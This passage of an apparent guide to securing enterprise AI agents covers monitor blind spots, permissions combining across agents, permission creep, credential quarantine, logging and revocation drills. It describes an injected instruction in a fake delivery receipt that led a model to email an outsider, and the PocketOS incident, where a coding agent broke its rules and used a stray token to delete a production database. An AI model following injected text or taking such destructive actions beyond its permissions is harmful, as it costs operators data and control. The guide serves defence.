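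A single run can never break this rule, because any run compared with itself satisfies it. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't detect any of these leaks, however good its model is.

Pandey and colleagues also gave 30 test cases to nine language models. When the models judged one action at a time, eight blocked nothing and the ninth blocked three cases, little more than the one harmless case it blocked. When they saw both runs together, eight models flagged all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as the scheduling assistant, didn't leak in 80 runs. The study therefore shows that monitors that judge one action at a time would miss such leaks, but it doesn't show that the leaks are common.

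A company can look for leaks through permitted actions by running the same task twice and changing one confidential fact between runs. For an invoice agent, the fact might be a note that the company is short of cash. If the replies to suppliers change, the note is influencing what the agent tells them. The company can prevent this by having a separate model write the replies without access to the note.

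### Permissions that combine across agents

Suppose one agent can add suppliers and another can pay them. Neither can pay an invented supplier alone, but together they can. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents may reach a forbidden ability by combining their abilities, even if neither could reach it alone. Approving each agent separately therefore doesn't show that the whole system is safe.

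In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a way to find risky combinations before anyone exploits them. The company draws a map of its agents, with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads. If two agents can message each other, arrows run both ways, because a reply can carry an attack back to the sender.

To keep the map manageable, the company includes only arrows between agents whose permissions reach far enough across the organisation. The distance between two different resources, a and b, is:

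d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth, in the company's organisation chart, of the smallest unit that contains both resources. F rises from 1 to 2 with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, two sensitive resources in the same finance team have D = 3 and F = 1.75, which gives a distance of about 0.014. If one is in finance and the other in engineering, D = 1 and the distance is about 0.22. The company chooses the distance at which an arrow goes on the map, then looks for three patterns:

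| Pattern | Example in accounts payable |
|---|---|
| An agent influences another agent whose access it can approve. | One agent approves new suppliers and also sends payment instructions to the agent that pays them. |
| An agent influences the agent that approves its access. | The invoice agent writes the summary that a reviewing agent reads before releasing its payments. |
| Influence connects areas that should stay separate. | An agent with payroll access writes to a folder that the supplier-email agent reads. |

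Parisel applies this to an invented company with ten agents. Two pairs of agents match the first two patterns, although all four agents stay within the limit on how widely one agent's authority may reach. The example doesn't show how many false warnings a real company would get. The method also misses some differences in risk, since it treats reading a file and deleting it as zero distance apart. A match is a reason to review the permissions, but it doesn't prove that an attack would work.

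*ChainCaps* (2026) enforces a related rule while agents work. Each piece of data carries limits on where it may go. Passing the data through more tools can tighten those limits, but loosening them requires a signed, one-time exception. In its evaluation, the main obstacle was writing accurate tool descriptions, rather than speed or compatibility with different models.

### Permissions that outlast their use

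An agent's permissions can also become excessive because nobody takes them away. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure this by counting the permissions an agent has at each step but doesn't need for that step. If Aₜ is the set it could use at step t and Pₜ is the set it needs, the total over T steps is:

exposure = |A₁ \ P₁| + |A₂ \ P₂| + … + |A_T \ P_T|

An invoice task might have three steps: read the invoice (R), look up the order (O) and propose the payment (P). The exposure depends on when permissions start and end:

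| When the agent holds permissions | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Exposure | Part left over from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them from the start | R, O, P | R, O, P | R, O, P | 6 | 3 |
| Each from its first use onwards | R | R, O | R, O, P | 3 | 3 |
| Each for one step only | R | O | P | 0 | 0 |

If a company grants permissions only when they are needed but never withdraws them, it removes only half of the exposure, because the permissions stay active after the need has passed.

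Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 constructed workflows for storage, communication and cloud services. Average exposure was 26 when the agent had all the task's permissions from the start, 13 when it gained them as needed, and zero when each permission lasted one step. Leftover permissions accounted for 13 in both of the first two cases. An agent with full access had an exposure of 117, of which 91 came from permissions the task never needed.

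They also gave Qwen2 7B, a small model, a simulated mail task. After it sent an approved email, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outsider. The model tried to do this in all 12 attacked runs. The second email went out in all nine runs where the sending permission was still in force, and in none of the three where it had expired. The agent completed its original task every time. But the researchers already knew which permission each step needed, so these are best-case results for short-lived permissions. The test also covered only one task and one model.

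A rushed pilot can leave an agent with permissions its task never needs. Suppose the invoice agent fails on credit notes during its pilot, and an administrator gives it a finance-wide role to keep the project on schedule. The agent then goes into regular use and keeps the role. The company should give every such exception an owner, a reason and an end date, and remove it automatically on that date. If the agent then fails on credit notes, the administrator can add the one permission it needs to process them.

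### Accounts and credentials the agent picks up

An agent may also gain access while it works. For instance, the invoice agent might register on a supplier's website to download invoices, and its new account might also let it place orders. Approving the registration would then let the agent buy things, though nobody had decided that it should.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) argues that approving a purchase doesn't determine what the agent may do with the resource it buys. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to spend 20 dollars on a cloud computer with read-only access. The price, order and receipt are correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. A refund would return the money but might leave the credential working.

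One proposed solution is to quarantine any account or credential the agent acquires. Separate software holds it, checks with the provider what it allows, and activates it only if that fits the task. Even after activation, the agent never sees the credential and has to use it through the software. In prepared tests, the system accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It works only if every new account or credential passes through it and the provider describes each one accurately.

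Agents may also use credentials they find, without any attacker telling them to. A company therefore shouldn't leave credentials in files that an agent can read.

### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and found a token for Railway, the company's hosting provider, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also worked for deletions. One call deleted the production data and, apparently,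 the recent backups.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent that Saturday serving people whose bookings they couldn't see. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, confirms the deletion and the use of the token. The two companies disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab writes that a token could already be limited to one project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account and the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS needed a token that could manage domains but not delete data, and he doesn't describe an ordinary token of that kind.

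Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour delay on deletions, during which users could undo them, but deletions through its API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API too.

According to Crane, the agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The agent later wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion shows that the written rules weren't enough to prevent it.

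The missing layers were a token limited to managing domains and a separate approval for deleting data. Each defence would have affected EchoLeak and PocketOS differently:

| Defence | EchoLeak | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | Reduced the harm, because Copilot could have read less | Prevented it, if the token could only manage domains |
| Approval for each sensitive action | Little help, because the app loaded the image without asking | Prevented it, if the approver noticed that the volume held production data |
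| A model that ranks instructions correctly | Prevented it, if Copilot had ignored the email | Prevented it only if the agent had obeyed its existing rules |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Prevented it, if they covered the Teams address | Prevented it, if the agent couldn't reach Railway |
| Delayed deletion | No help | Reduced the harm to a short interruption |
| Logs | Only recorded it, and perhaps only at Microsoft | Only recorded it |

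### What to log and what to look for

For every action, the company needs a record that links the user, the agent, the grant and the effect. For the payment of invoice 1042, it might contain:

| Field | Example | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| User and task | `clerk-204`, this morning's invoices | An action that belongs to no task |
| Agent | `invoice-agent`, with its model and software versions | An agent that isn't on the company's register |
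| Grant | `grant-1042-1`, from `approval-88`, expiring at 10:00:00 | A payment without a grant, or two payments under one |
| Call and decision | `release_payment(invoice=1042)`, allowed, with the policy version | Repeated refusals followed by a slightly different call that succeeds |
| Sources | The email, the PDF and order PO-311 | An important value that appears only in an outsider's document |
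| Effect | 4,800 euros to supplier 17, with the bank's reference | A different amount or account from the one in the grant |

The enforcement point and the payment service should each keep their own log, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit either. If a payment appears in the bank's records but not in the enforcement point's log, something has bypassed the enforcement point. The PocketOS deletion would have shown up as an entry at Railway with no matching approval. The logs should refer to documents by number and digest rather than copy them in full, or they will become another store of confidential data to protect.

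Someone also has to look for harm that leaves a normal record. Each month, a person who doesn't process invoices could compare a random sample of payments with delivery notes, timesheets and suppliers' statements. If nobody can confirm that the work behind a payment was done, the invoice may be false, even if every field in the log is correct.

### Expiry, reviews and revocation drills

Every grant should expire when its task ends, and every exception on its end date. Software can check daily for permissions that should have expired but are still active. If people keep renewing the same exception, the agent's normal role probably lacks a permission it needs.

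The company should review its agents' combined permissions whenever it adds an agent, a tool or a shared folder, because each can create a new path between agents. The reviewer traces every path that starts with text outsiders can write and ends in an action such as releasing money. A path fails the review if it contains neither a fixed rule nor a person's approval, even if each agent's own permissions look reasonable. The review should also cover accounts the agents have opened and tokens stored in files they can read.

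A revocation drill tests whether the company can stop an agent quickly. Partway through a test batch, someone withdraws the invoice agent's access and times how long each service takes to refuse it. The drill should include sub-agents, scheduled jobs and accounts on suppliers' websites. If a call still succeeds, the service is accepting old credentials. If tokens last an hour and a service never checks whether they have been revoked, an agent that makes a call every two seconds could make 1,800 more calls.

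The same drill should include replacing each of the agent's credentials. If an unrelated system stops working, it was sharing the agent's credential. If nobody knows who issued a credential or what it is for, the company has found a token like the one at PocketOS.

The company should also practise recovering from a deletion. In a copy of the system, a tester deletes a database with the agent's own credentials and tries to restore it. If the backups disappear too, or the deletion can't be undone, the company needs backups that those credentials can't reach. The tester should delete through the programming interface as well as the dashboard, because at Railway only dashboard deletions had the 48-hour delay.
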